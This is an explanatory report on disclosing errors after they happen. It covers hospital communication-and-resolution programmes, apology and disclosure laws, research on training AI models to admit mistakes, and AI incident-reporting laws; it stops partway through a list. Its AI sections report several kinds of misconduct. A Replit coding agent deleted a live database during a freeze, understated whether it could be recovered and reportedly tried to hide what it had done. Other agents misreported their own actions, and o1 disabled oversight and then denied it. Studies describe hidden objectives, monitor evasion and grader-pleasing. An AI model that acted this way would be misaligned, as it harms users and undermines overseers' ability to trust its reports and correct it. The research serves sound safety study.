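Two hospital systems, Beth Israel Deaconess and Baystate, each ran CARe at a large teaching hospital and two small community hospitals. Mello, Roche and colleagues (2020) set out the procedure in *Ensuring successful implementation of communication-and-resolution programmes*.

The man who received a double dose of morphine would qualify for the programme because the overdose kept him in hospital longer. Somebody talks to him about what happened, and the risk managers offer the nurse support from a colleague and coaching for such conversations. The hospital investigates, and if it finds that substandard care may have caused significant harm, it refers the case to its insurer, which does its own review.

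The hospital and the insurer then invite the patient to a meeting, explain their findings and apologise. They offer him money if substandard medical care caused him serious harm. They tell him beforehand that he may bring a lawyer, which Michigan did only sometimes.

### What happened after 989 events

Michelle Mello helped build the 2007 model, which predicted that claims would rise if hospitals disclosed more injuries. She later led the first study of CARe's results, *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017), which examined how the hospitals handled 989 events between 2013 and 2015.

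Of these events, 91% did not qualify for compensation. Duff-Brown (2017) gives the reasons in *In patient injury cases, revealing facts...*, an article for Stanford University, where Mello worked. In about three-quarters of cases, the care had met the expected standard. In about a third, medical care had not caused the injury, and some cases fell into both groups. In 181 events, most of them ineligible, the hospitals made a small gesture such as waiving a bill or giving out meal vouchers. Most of the programme's work was therefore explaining injuries that were nobody's fault. Mello thought these explanations might prevent lawsuits that arise from misunderstandings.

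Five per cent of the events led to a claim or lawsuit. Most injured patients never claim, and in the New York study by Localio's team, only about 3% of negligently injured patients had done so. CARe's rate would probably be higher than that with or without disclosure, since the programme took fairly serious injuries and 60 of its events came in because the patient had already announced a plan to sue. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell whether the programme prevented claims or caused them.

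When the hospitals paid, the median amount was $75,000 and the largest was $2 million. Duff-Brown contrasts the median with the roughly $225,000 that successful malpractice plaintiffs typically received nationwide in 2015. But patients with modest injuries often cannot find a lawyer, so the national figure probably reflects worse injuries. The lower payments in Massachusetts could mean that CARe compensated people who would otherwise have received nothing, or that it paid some people too little.

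The hospitals and their insurers also decided for themselves which events qualified. Earlier research on medical injuries had found that care was acceptable in a similar share of cases, which makes it less likely that they were biased in their own favour.

### The comparison with other hospitals

In *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared trends at four of the participating hospitals with trends at similar hospitals that had no such programme. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*, the comparison group consisted of three teaching hospitals and two community hospitals. The data ran from about six years before CARe began until 2017.

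This design is stronger than Michigan's. Suppose claims at a hospital fall by 30% after it starts disclosing errors. Researchers who studied only that hospital might attribute the whole fall to the programme. But if claims at similar nearby hospitals fell by 20% over the same years, most of the fall probably had another cause, such as a change in state law.

The researchers counted any written request for compensation that reached the insurer, even if the hospital had started it, so a hospital that told many more patients about errors and then paid them would have had a higher count. Instead, the rate of new claims fell at the community hospitals and stayed flat in the comparison group. Accounts of the study differ on whether it fell at one or both of the teaching hospitals. Medical Xpress' *Study finds hospital communication-and-resolution programs do not expand liability risk* (2018), a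 press release from one of the hospitals involved in the research, adds that legal defence costs fell at both. Total liability costs and the average payment did not change significantly, and none of the four hospitals did worse after the programme began.

Baystate insured itself, as Michigan did, but Beth Israel Deaconess shared an insurer with other teaching hospitals. The results are therefore some evidence that a hospital does not need its own insurance company.

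The study has several weaknesses. The hospitals volunteered, and their leaders may have been unusually good at dealing with injured patients. With only four hospitals, the researchers could have missed a modest rise in costs. A state law passed in 2012 applied to both these hospitals and the comparison hospitals, so it cannot explain the difference between them. But the law required disclosure of some harmful events, protected apologies and made patients give 180 days' notice before suing. The study therefore compared a full programme, including investigations and offers of money, with whatever other hospitals did under the same law, rather than comparing candour with silence.

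Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed the study for Jotwell in 2019, pointed out that it covered only CARe's first four and a half years. In her research on other reforms of injury law, early benefits tended to shrink and some costs tended to grow. Malpractice claims can also take five years to appear or to be settled, so the study would have missed some claims from the later part of the period it covered.

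Even so, these are the best data on whether disclosure with compensation is affordable. The 2007 forecast of rising claims may still be right for hospitals that admit errors without offering compensation.

### Hospitals that did not make the offers

Other hospitals found the approach much harder. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) funded seven demonstration projects on patient safety and malpractice, four of which tried to create programmes loosely based on Michigan's. AHRQ published an evaluation of the results.

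| Project | Where it was tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Five teaching hospitals | Staff explained most injuries but seldom accepted responsibility or offered money |
| Illinois | A university hospital and ten community hospitals | Claims and costs fell at the university hospital; the other ten supplied too little data to judge |
| Texas | Six university institutions | Staff received training, but the hospitals did not manage to set up programmes |
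| Washington State | Three hospitals and two groups of clinics | Staff put only 30 cases through the programme |

Hospitals in the New York programme explained harm more readily than they accepted responsibility for it. Among the first 125 events, staff explained the reason for the harm in 88% of cases and expressed sympathy in 64%, but gave an apology that accepted responsibility in only 13%. The programme's decision-makers concluded that substandard care had injured the patient in 30 of the 125 cases, but they thought compensation appropriate in just nine of those 30 and a waiver of medical bills in 12.

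Twenty of the 125 patients or families went on to make a claim or sue. Under its own programme, the hospital had attributed the injury to substandard care in 11 of these cases, but it had offered compensation in only three of them. Mello, Roche and colleagues report that the New York hospitals made offers in only one in six cases where substandard care had caused harm. Insurers preferred to wait for a formal demand unless the case was indefensible.

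The hospitals gave several reasons for holding back. New York had no law to keep apologies out of court. Staff also worried that negotiating with a patient who had no lawyer would look coercive, and that any mention of money would invite claims. The worry about coercion is reasonable, but a hospital can deal with it by telling the patient to get a lawyer, as Lexington did.

In Washington State, the hospital and the doctor often had different insurers, which might disagree about whether to support the programme. Doctors feared punishment by the state medical board. Some managers wanted other hospitals to go first, or waited for a case serious enough to justify the effort but not too expensive.

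In the Texas project, researchers examined 124 settlement agreements from ordinary malpractice claims between 2001 and 2012 and found that 89% contained a nondisclosure clause. Such a clause may prevent a patient who knows everything about the error from warning anyone else.

Mello, Roche and colleagues interviewed staff in Massachusetts about why CARe had fared better. Two respected senior doctors led it, and a single insurer handled most cases. Flow charts set out when to refer a case and when to offer money, which left staff less room to argue against an awkward conclusion. New York's risk managers had resisted such rules because "every case is individual".

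CARe also had full-time project managers, paid for by a research grant, who kept asking whether the hospital had reached a decision and contacted the family. Risk managers elsewhere had to fit the programme around their existing jobs. The interviewees had helped to run CARe and may have described it too favourably, and the researchers were not fully independent of the alliance behind it. But AHRQ's account of the projects that struggled also repeatedly mentions a lack of dedicated staff. The six early adopters in *Communication-and-resolution programs* stressed that hospitals should expect results to take time, whereas the federal projects had about three years.

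### How patients fared

Low costs benefit hospitals, but patients could still be unhappy. The best-known study of patients' experiences is small. In 2017, Jennifer Moore and colleagues published interviews with 27 patients, three relatives and ten staff at three American hospitals with such programmes. Patient Safety Learning's *Patients' experiences with communication and resolution programs after medical injury* reports that 18 of the 30 patients and relatives had a positive experience overall. Many felt a strong need to be heard that the hospital had not met. They also said hospitals rarely told them what was being done to prevent the same injury from happening again.

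Twenty-seven of the 30 had received compensation, according to *What patients really want physicians to do after a medical error* in Becker's Hospital Review. The researchers chose people who had accepted a settlement or run out of time to sue. These patients had therefore got more from their hospitals than most, yet 40% did not describe the experience as positive. The study contains very little about the far larger group who receive an explanation but no money, like nine in ten of the patients in Massachusetts.

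Lawsuits can leave patients dissatisfied too. Moore, who now publishes as Jennifer Schulz, gives an example in *Resolution After Medical Injuries* (Schulz, 2025). A 14-year-old girl went to hospital with a severe allergic reaction, and a nurse gave her 3 milligrams of adrenaline instead of the 0.3 ordered. She nearly died and spent four days on a ventilator. The hospital told the family about the overdose that day, but they had to sue for compensation. The lawsuit brought money but no apology, and the girl never got to speak to the staff who had treated her. She later said she still wanted to meet them and to know what the hospital had learned. Schulz wants such programmes to replace negligence lawsuits and chose the case to illustrate her argument, so it cannot show how common this outcome is.

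The effect on safety is even less certain. CARe's investigations led to new labels for high-risk drugs and electronic tags that help surgeons find missing sponges. Clearer labels might well prevent another morphine error, but these changes don't show that fewer patients were hurt. In 2018 Thomas Gallagher, the physician whose surveys showed how doctors avoid admitting mistakes, called the link between these programmes and patient safety "largely theoretical". A later review of ways to reduce complaints and claims, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, found no study that measured patients' deaths or injuries as an outcome.

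### What apology laws do

Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia have apology laws. These laws are based on the idea that doctors stay silent because a lawyer could quote them to a jury, and that patients who receive an apology are less likely to sue. The English rule on apologies comes with a duty to explain what happened, whereas an American apology law on its own leaves a doctor free to say nothing.

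The most detailed evaluation is *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, by McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019). They obtained eight years of claims data from a national insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The data included details missing from public records, so the researchers could study the frequency of claims and the cost of each claim separately. Because only some states had apology laws, they could also estimate the laws' effect.

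The laws had no substantial effect on the chance of a claim or the average payment for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment rose. The researchers concluded that apology laws increase malpractice risk on balance.

They attribute the difference to what patients already know. Surgical patients are more likely to be aware of the risks, so an apology may tell them little that is new. A patient whose doctor chose the wrong drug may not know that anything went wrong until the doctor apologises. The law keeps the apology out of the trial, but the patient still knows about the error and can look for other evidence of it. The 2007 model describes the same mechanism.

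Van Horn gave Claims Journal (2019) a blunter explanation: "people sue for money." An injured patient who cannot work still has bills to pay after a sincere apology. That would help explain why apology laws did worse than CARe, which could also offer money. But the two studies covered different doctors and states, so they do not directly test whether the offer of money made the difference.

*Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises contrary evidence from Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were 13% (about $32,000) lower in states with apology laws. They used the National Practitioner Data Bank, which records only claims that ended in a payment. If apology laws encourage extra claims for minor injuries, the average payment could fall while the total paid rises. This cannot fully explain why the two studies differ, because McMichael's team found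 higher average payments for doctors who did not perform surgery. The data McMichael's team used are more complete but come from a single specialty.

These state comparisons also do not show how many doctors apologised or what they said. A law that few doctors knew about would do little to change their behaviour. It is therefore safer to conclude that apology laws have not reliably reduced litigation than that apologies cause lawsuits. An apology law may still help a hospital that has already decided to disclose errors. Massachusetts had such a law, and the New York hospitals cited the lack of one as a reason for not apologising.

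### Requirements to disclose

In 2001 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, began requiring them to tell patients about the outcomes of their care, including unanticipated ones. Compliance seems to have been patchy. Researchers including the chief medical officer of CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals and doctors, analysed 434 malpractice claims from 2012 and 2013. According to *Disclosure of Errors Not Documented*, very few of the patients' records mentioned a disclosure or an apology. The true rate of disclosure was probably higher, because some doctors may have spoken to the patient without writing it down, and patients who sue may be those who were told least.

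Pennsylvania went further in 2002 with its MCARE law. A health worker who discovers a "serious event" must report it within 24 hours, and the hospital must notify the patient in writing within seven days of the event or its discovery. A serious event is one that compromises a patient's safety and causes death or an unanticipated injury that needs additional care. The hospital may write to a relative instead if the patient agrees, and must write to an adult member of the immediate family if the patient cannot consent, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. The letter does not count as an admission of liability.

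The morphine patient would qualify because the overdose put him in a high-dependency unit. In Pennsylvania he would get a letter within a week, a firmer deadline than England's, but he could learn much less from it than from the English meeting and follow-up.

The best evidence on the law's effects comes from UPMC, a large hospital group in the state. Between May 2002 and June 2011, its hospitals disclosed 15,028 serious events, roughly one for every 106 admissions. Patients made 1,302 malpractice claims in that time. The number of disclosures grew, but the annual rate of claims stayed between 0.62 and 1.03 per 1,000 admissions. Written disclosure did not cause a large increase in claims, although the data cannot rule out a smaller effect without a comparison group.

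However, in 195 pairs of claims matched for characteristics such as severity of harm, those that followed a disclosure cost 2.71 times as much as the others (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 4.72). The disclosure letter may have helped patients build stronger cases. Staff may also have been more willing to disclose events when the hospital was clearly at fault, and those claims would have led to larger payments anyway.

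These figures do not show how many serious events went undisclosed, and no published audit appears to have measured this across the state. Hospitals still have to decide which injuries count, and the state issued new guidance on this in April 2026, according to PAMED's *2026 Final Updated Guidance for Acute Healthcare Facility Determinations of Reporting Requirements* (2026). England's regulator had to issue similar guidance in 2022.

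The federal government has recently begun to apply mild pressure too. UW Medicine's *National effort to improve responses to patient harm* (2026) reports that in May 2026 more than 5,000 American healthcare facilities had to declare for the first time whether they had a communication-and-resolution programme, though they are not required to have one. Gallagher told UW Medicine that even among hospitals with a programme, "most are flying blind" about how well it works. The field still has no standard measures of performance, so a hospital that offers compensation in every deserving case and one that offers it in one in six could both truthfully declare that they have a programme.

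Some advocates would prefer the law to require hospitals to run a full programme. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) acknowledge the appeal but warn that it could lead to "check-the-box" compliance, which patients and staff in England also complained about under the statutory duty. They would rather see governments reward hospitals that run their programmes well.

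## AI models trained to admit their errors

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent should have changed nothing, but it deleted a live database that included data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

Accounts differ on what the agent did next. According to Fortune, it admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it, calling it "a catastrophic failure on my part". Tom's Hardware reported that the agent apparently tried to cover up its failures and confessed only "when pushed". In both accounts Lemkin had to ask. The agent also told him that he could not restore the database, but he later found that it was possible, writing in a post reproduced by LatestLY that "the rollback did work".

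If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up on data he could recover. He could not tell whether it had made up the answer or did not know about the recovery option. Either way, an admission is much less useful if it misstates the damage. The agent also said it had "panicked". People often give that excuse, so a model trained on human writing could produce it whatever had caused the deletion.

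Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent uses during development, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures protect customers even when the agent's account of what it did is false.

### Failures that users do not notice

Many failures are harder to notice than Lemkin's empty database. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 6,623 descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user had not wanted. In about one in ten of these, the agent had misreported its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported updating that file.

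The researchers then showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on these posts and asked them to rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). False accounts of an agent's own actions were among the failures rated both serious and hard to notice.

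These ratings are opinions. Nobody planted errors and counted how many of them users caught. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and some may have considered a failure more serious because it was hard to see. The Reddit posts are biased in a different way, because people can't complain about a false report they never discovered. The true share of such failures is therefore probably higher than one in ten.

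One participant stopped trusting the agent's summaries and now reads every change it makes. Programmers can do this fairly easily because their software lists the changes. The pharmacist who missed the hospital agent's doubled dose could check every medication list against the ward's records, but then the agent would save her little time. An agent that reliably reported its own mistakes would help her a great deal.

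### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It published a new version on 29 October 2026 and introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of its five values is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

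A model could satisfy that by answering questions truthfully, but a new section on human oversight goes further. It says models should make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that they should flag any evidence of misalignment, meaning goals or conduct that depart from what people intended. OpenAI's memory rules also tell models not to claim that something has been stored or deleted if they do not know. A similar rule about databases would have covered the Replit agent's statement that recovery was impossible.

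Another change may weaken the duty to report. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has moved the Spec's principle "Control and communicate side effects" from the highest level of authority, where only OpenAI can set the rules, to a level where users can override it. A patient in England may also decline to hear the details of an error that harmed him, but a pharmacist who tells an agent to stop reporting the side effects of its actions is giving up information that matters mainly to her patients.

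The new version also groups misaligned goals with execution errors, which its predecessor listed separately, and OpenAI now treats both as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate. Patient-safety researchers similarly distinguish violations from errors, which is useful because the remedies differ. If an agent doubles a dose because it misread a table, a clearer table may help, but if it skips a required check to finish sooner, the developer has to change how it trains the model.

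Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for the Claude models, published in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be honest about what it did and did not do and about any mistakes it made, as a conscientious professional would be. Claude should also share relevant information by default, although other considerations can outweigh this. The strictest rule is that Claude should report rogue behaviour, such as an AI system evading human control, whether the behaviour is its own or another system's, even if nobody has asked.

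Like the clinical duty of candour, that last rule requires disclosure without being asked. But a wrongly copied dose is not rogue behaviour, so it would come under the weaker default. Claude owes these reports to Anthropic, the operator and the user, and neither company's document gives the patient with the wrong medication list a right to be told anything.

Both documents also describe how models are intended to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick points out. How a model behaves depends on its training, which can work against the written rules.

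### How training can reward hiding an error

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for hiding a mistake that its grader, the person or program scoring its answers, fails to catch. Simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose that a correct answer scores 1 and an answer the grader recognises as wrong scores 0. The grader catches a share *q* of the errors that the model does not admit, and it gives a score of *a* to a wrong answer that comes with an admission. A hidden error then earns 1 − *q* on average, so hiding pays better than admitting whenever

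1 − *q* > *a*

Suppose a grader gives 1 to answers it judges correct and 0 to answers it judges wrong, and catches 30% of hidden errors. A model that hides an error then scores 0.7 on average. If the grader treats an admitted error like any other wrong answer, a model that admits one scores 0. Training will then favour concealment, even if nobody intended this.

A developer can raise the score for admissions or catch more errors. A score above 0.7 would make admissions worthwhile, but a confessed failure would then score almost as well as a correct answer, so the model would have less incentive to get the answer right. Catching more errors avoids that problem, but it becomes harder as models take on work that their graders cannot easily check.

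This arithmetic shows only what training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models learn to please their graders. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often.

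The run included no safety training, which OpenAI's released models do receive, and the experiment did not measure whether the models hid mistakes. It does show that the incentive in the arithmetic can shape a model's behaviour. It also suggests that a model that has learned to admit errors because its grader rewards admissions may admit fewer when it works for a pharmacist who would rather have a finished list.

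In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) set out to learn whether a small amount of further training could make models less likely to deny their own misconduct. They cite an earlier study by Meinke and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1 took a forbidden action, such as disabling a mechanism for overseeing it, and then mostly denied this when questioned.

### Self-report fine-tuning

To train OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Li and colleagues wrote two short dialogues for each of 385 factual questions at high-school level, 770 in all. The model answers correctly in one and falsely in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The dialogues without an error teach the model to stand by a correct answer, which discourages it from confessing to everything.

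The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these dialogues and then tested it on very different tasks, in which the model had to do a job for a user over 20 to 150 steps. In half of the runs, its instructions also contained a second objective that went against the user's interests and an order to keep that objective secret. Afterwards the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

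They measured the answers with an F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's admissions that are true. Recall is the share of the runs with a hidden objective in which the model admits it. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and runs from 0 to 1. Take an invented test of 200 runs, 100 of them with a hidden objective. The model admits to 97 of the 100 and falsely confesses in one of the others. Precision is 97 out of 98, recall is 97 out of 100, and F1 is 0.98. A model that denied everything would give the right answer in half of the runs, but it would have an F1 of 0 because it never made a true admission. A model that confessed every time would have perfect recall but a precision of only 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

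The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 on average across the tasks, while the original GPT-4.1 scored 0. The fine-tuned model made false confessions in at most 1% of the runs without a hidden objective. Hidden objectives would presumably be much rarer in ordinary use than in this test, so false confessions could still outnumber true ones. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed 28% to 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. The researchers also gave the fine-tuned model an innocent cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something. In three of the four tasks, this made no difference to how much it revealed.

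Surprisingly, practice at admitting wrong answers to school questions had this effect. Li and colleagues changed the training to find the cause, and two of their results matter for candour.

The first concerns whose mistakes the model admits. The original training taught the model both to give false answers and to admit they were false. When the researchers trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers already written into the dialogue, most of the benefit disappeared. The model seems to have needed practice at admitting errors it would make itself.

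The researchers also found hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call those answers false largely removed the effect on hidden objectives, but much of the effect returned when it was trained to call them true, as it appeared to believe. Self-report fine-tuning therefore seems to teach a model to say what it already believes, which does not help with a mistake it has not recognised. If the hospital's agent doubled the dose because it misread a table, it would sincerely tell the pharmacist that the list was correct. The English duty, too, starts only with awareness of an incident.

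### What the fine-tuning left unchanged

The model answered questions about its hidden objective, but Li and colleagues did not test whether it would mention the objective without being asked. People have to suspect a problem before they ask about it, and the morphine patient and his daughter did not suspect one.

The order and wording of the questions also mattered. The researchers got the most information by starting with a multiple-choice question and moving gradually to open ones. When they began with open questions, the model denied or refused more often. It was also less forthcoming when they asked whether it had done anything harmful. They suspect that earlier training had made models averse to describing themselves with words like "harmful". Part of the difference arose because some of the hidden objectives were undesirable but not clearly harmful. A pharmacist who asks an agent whether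 everything is all right might therefore learn less than one who asks it to confirm each dose.

The model carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before and evaded a monitoring program about as well. An admission could still help the developer find and correct the behaviour, but the researchers did not test that.

The admissions also covered the model's instructions rather than its actions. The model reported its hidden objective whether or not it had achieved it, and its rate of achieving it ranged from 45% to 100%. Telling a user that the model had secret instructions is useful, but the user may also need to know what it did.

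Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow a developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's. It followed the developer's 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the original model. In the main test, the developer's instructions included an order to keep the objective secret, so some of the apparent honesty may have been disobedience. The researchers doubt that disobedience was the main cause, but they could not fully separate the two. The model could also read its hidden objectives in the instructions, and it might find an objective picked up during training harder to describe.

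### A reviewer that the user does not have to call

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, tried to avoid some of these problems by separating the model that does the work from the one that reports on it. They fine-tuned a small set of extra parameters that stay off while the model writes its answer. Software then switches them on and prompts the model to review that answer. Because this "honest persona" is inactive during the work, training it cannot make the model worse at the task.

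The researchers tested the training on a version of Llama 3.3 that others had deliberately corrupted. This model had learned to exploit invented quirks in its scoring system, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. It never admitted this behaviour before the new training. The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the responses that showed the behaviour and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the others.

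An ordinary copy of Llama, which had no information about the invented quirks, caught only 46.1% when it reviewed the same responses. This is good evidence that the honest persona used information that an outside reader could not get from the text. That matters because a model's own report is useful mainly when it contains something an inspector could not find without it. But the researchers trained each version only once, tried several review prompts and reported the best, and used artificial quirks that may not resemble everyday errors.

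A hospital could run such a review after every medication list, so the pharmacist would not have to suspect an error first. This is closer to volunteering an error than answering her question is. But in the researchers' design, the user never sees the review. The hospital or the developer would have to decide whether to pass it on and, at the same error rate, would also have to deal with 47 false alarms for every 1,000 lists without errors.

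### Predicting behaviour and admitting an act

Before giving an AI agent access to patients' records, a hospital might ask it whether it would tell the pharmacist about a wrong dose. Two studies from 2026 suggest that its answer would be of very little use.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, covering conduct such as lying under pressure and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. They also asked each model to predict its own behaviour, and compared these predictions with those from other sources. A correlation of 1 between predicted and actual behaviour would mean that the predictions tracked perfectly which situations brought out more of the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they did not track this at all.

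| Who made the prediction | What the predictor had to go on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured behaviour in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, about the first one | The same measured behaviour | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
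| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

The models predicted their own behaviour better when they had more information, but they seemed to have no special insight into themselves. When they were given the exact questions, their descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour no better than their descriptions of AI agents in general. Larger and more recent models were not detectably better at self-prediction than small ones, although the study could have missed a modest improvement.

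On tests where a high rate of the behaviour was harmful, the models also estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than a typical AI agent's. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing their main results, but a check they had planned beforehand found that the models understated their behaviour. They conclude that a model's statement that it would not do something should not reassure anyone.

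Contreras (2026) used questionnaires and reached a similar result in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The 25 models described their own habits, such as caution, deference and long-windedness, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same habits. The average correlation between the models' descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the human raters thought it much more guarded.

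When AI models rated the writing instead, their ratings for one trait, helpful engagement with the user, matched the self-descriptions much better than the human ratings did (0.53 against 0.18). With only 25 models, this could be due to chance. If the result is real, a developer who used a second AI system to check a model's self-description might find agreement where a human would not.

Neither study asked a model to admit something it had done, which is a different task. The nurse in the morphine case would have to estimate how often she makes dosing errors from many nights, most of which she has forgotten, but she can check the drug chart to see what she gave the patient last night. A model that has just completed a task often has a similar record, because the conversation and a log of its actions are still available to it when it answers. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a system able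 to look up its own record could describe itself accurately without being able to introspect.

Poor self-prediction is therefore weak evidence against trained admissions, and the results of Li and colleagues can be right at the same time. But the accuracy of an admission depends on the record the agent can consult. The hospital's agent may start each day without access to the previous day's conversation, so if the pharmacist asks on Tuesday about a list from Monday, the agent can only guess unless someone has given it Monday's log. If the log is available, another program could read it just as well and would be less likely to describe the agent's work too favourably.

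An agent's explanations are less reliable than its accounts of its actions, because a log shows what the agent did but not why. Lemkin, for example, could confirm that his database was gone, but he had no way to confirm that the agent had panicked. Researchers have tested models' explanations by slipping hints into questions and checking whether a model mentioned them when it explained its answer. Dietz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time.

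### Whether trained honesty carries over

No developer can train a model on every mistake it might make, so honesty learned in some situations has to carry over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that this can happen. They trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misconduct fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well also helped.

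Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. The models' scores on that test improved, but separate audits found no improvement in their behaviour. This might be a reason for developers who want candid models to explain to them why people need to hear about errors, instead of only training them to confess. Test scores can also mislead, since a model can do well on a test of candour because it has practised for that test.

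Others at the company are less optimistic. Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic group that studies the inner workings of models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two claims are compatible. Kutasov's team showed in controlled experiments that some methods carried over to some new situations. Lindsey gave a general judgement about what often happens, without a new experiment. That judgement is probably the safer guide for somebody deciding whether to rely on a model's candour, because it concerns ordinary results rather than the best of several methods.

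The work by Li and colleagues supports both views. A model trained to admit wrong answers to school questions also made admissions on very different tasks, which is as large a jump as any in this research. But most of the benefit vanished when the researchers stopped training the model to make the mistakes itself, a detail few people would have expected to matter. They tested one model on four tasks, and in all of them the model had to admit to a secret instruction.

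None of these experiments measured how often a model reports an ordinary mistake without being asked. Before relying on its agent, a hospital could test this on old cases in which the agent is known to make dosing errors. It could give the agent a way to notice the errors afterwards and count how often the agent tells the pharmacist.

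## Laws that make AI developers and hospitals report AI failures

Companies bear the legal duties to report AI failures, and no law requires an AI model to admit a mistake. The newest duties require developers to report certain failures to a government office. As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Two bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, would create a national duty.

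| Law or bill | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident, including a single death | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million per violation |
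| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in urgent cases | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As in California | Similar, but loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, or the police in urgent cases | $1 million per violation per day |
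| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Developers that the Secretary of Commerce designates | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, stolen models, some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | Secretary of Commerce | $2 million per violation per day |

Before these laws, reporting was largely up to the companies. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, looked for frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found none. Some of the companies regularly published reports on how criminals and foreign governments had misused their models, but misuse by others is easier to publicise than a company's own mistakes.

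### What developers must report

The AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which a developer can sign to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model. It has 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

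According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code, signatories must also look for incidents by monitoring news reports, research papers and incident databases, and by giving users and outsiders a way to report problems. The English duty of candour has no such requirement.

The Act has a separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes much medical AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in some cases until August 2028. Even under those rules, makers would report most injuries caused by AI medical devices through the existing system for device incidents.

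California's trigger is much narrower. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured
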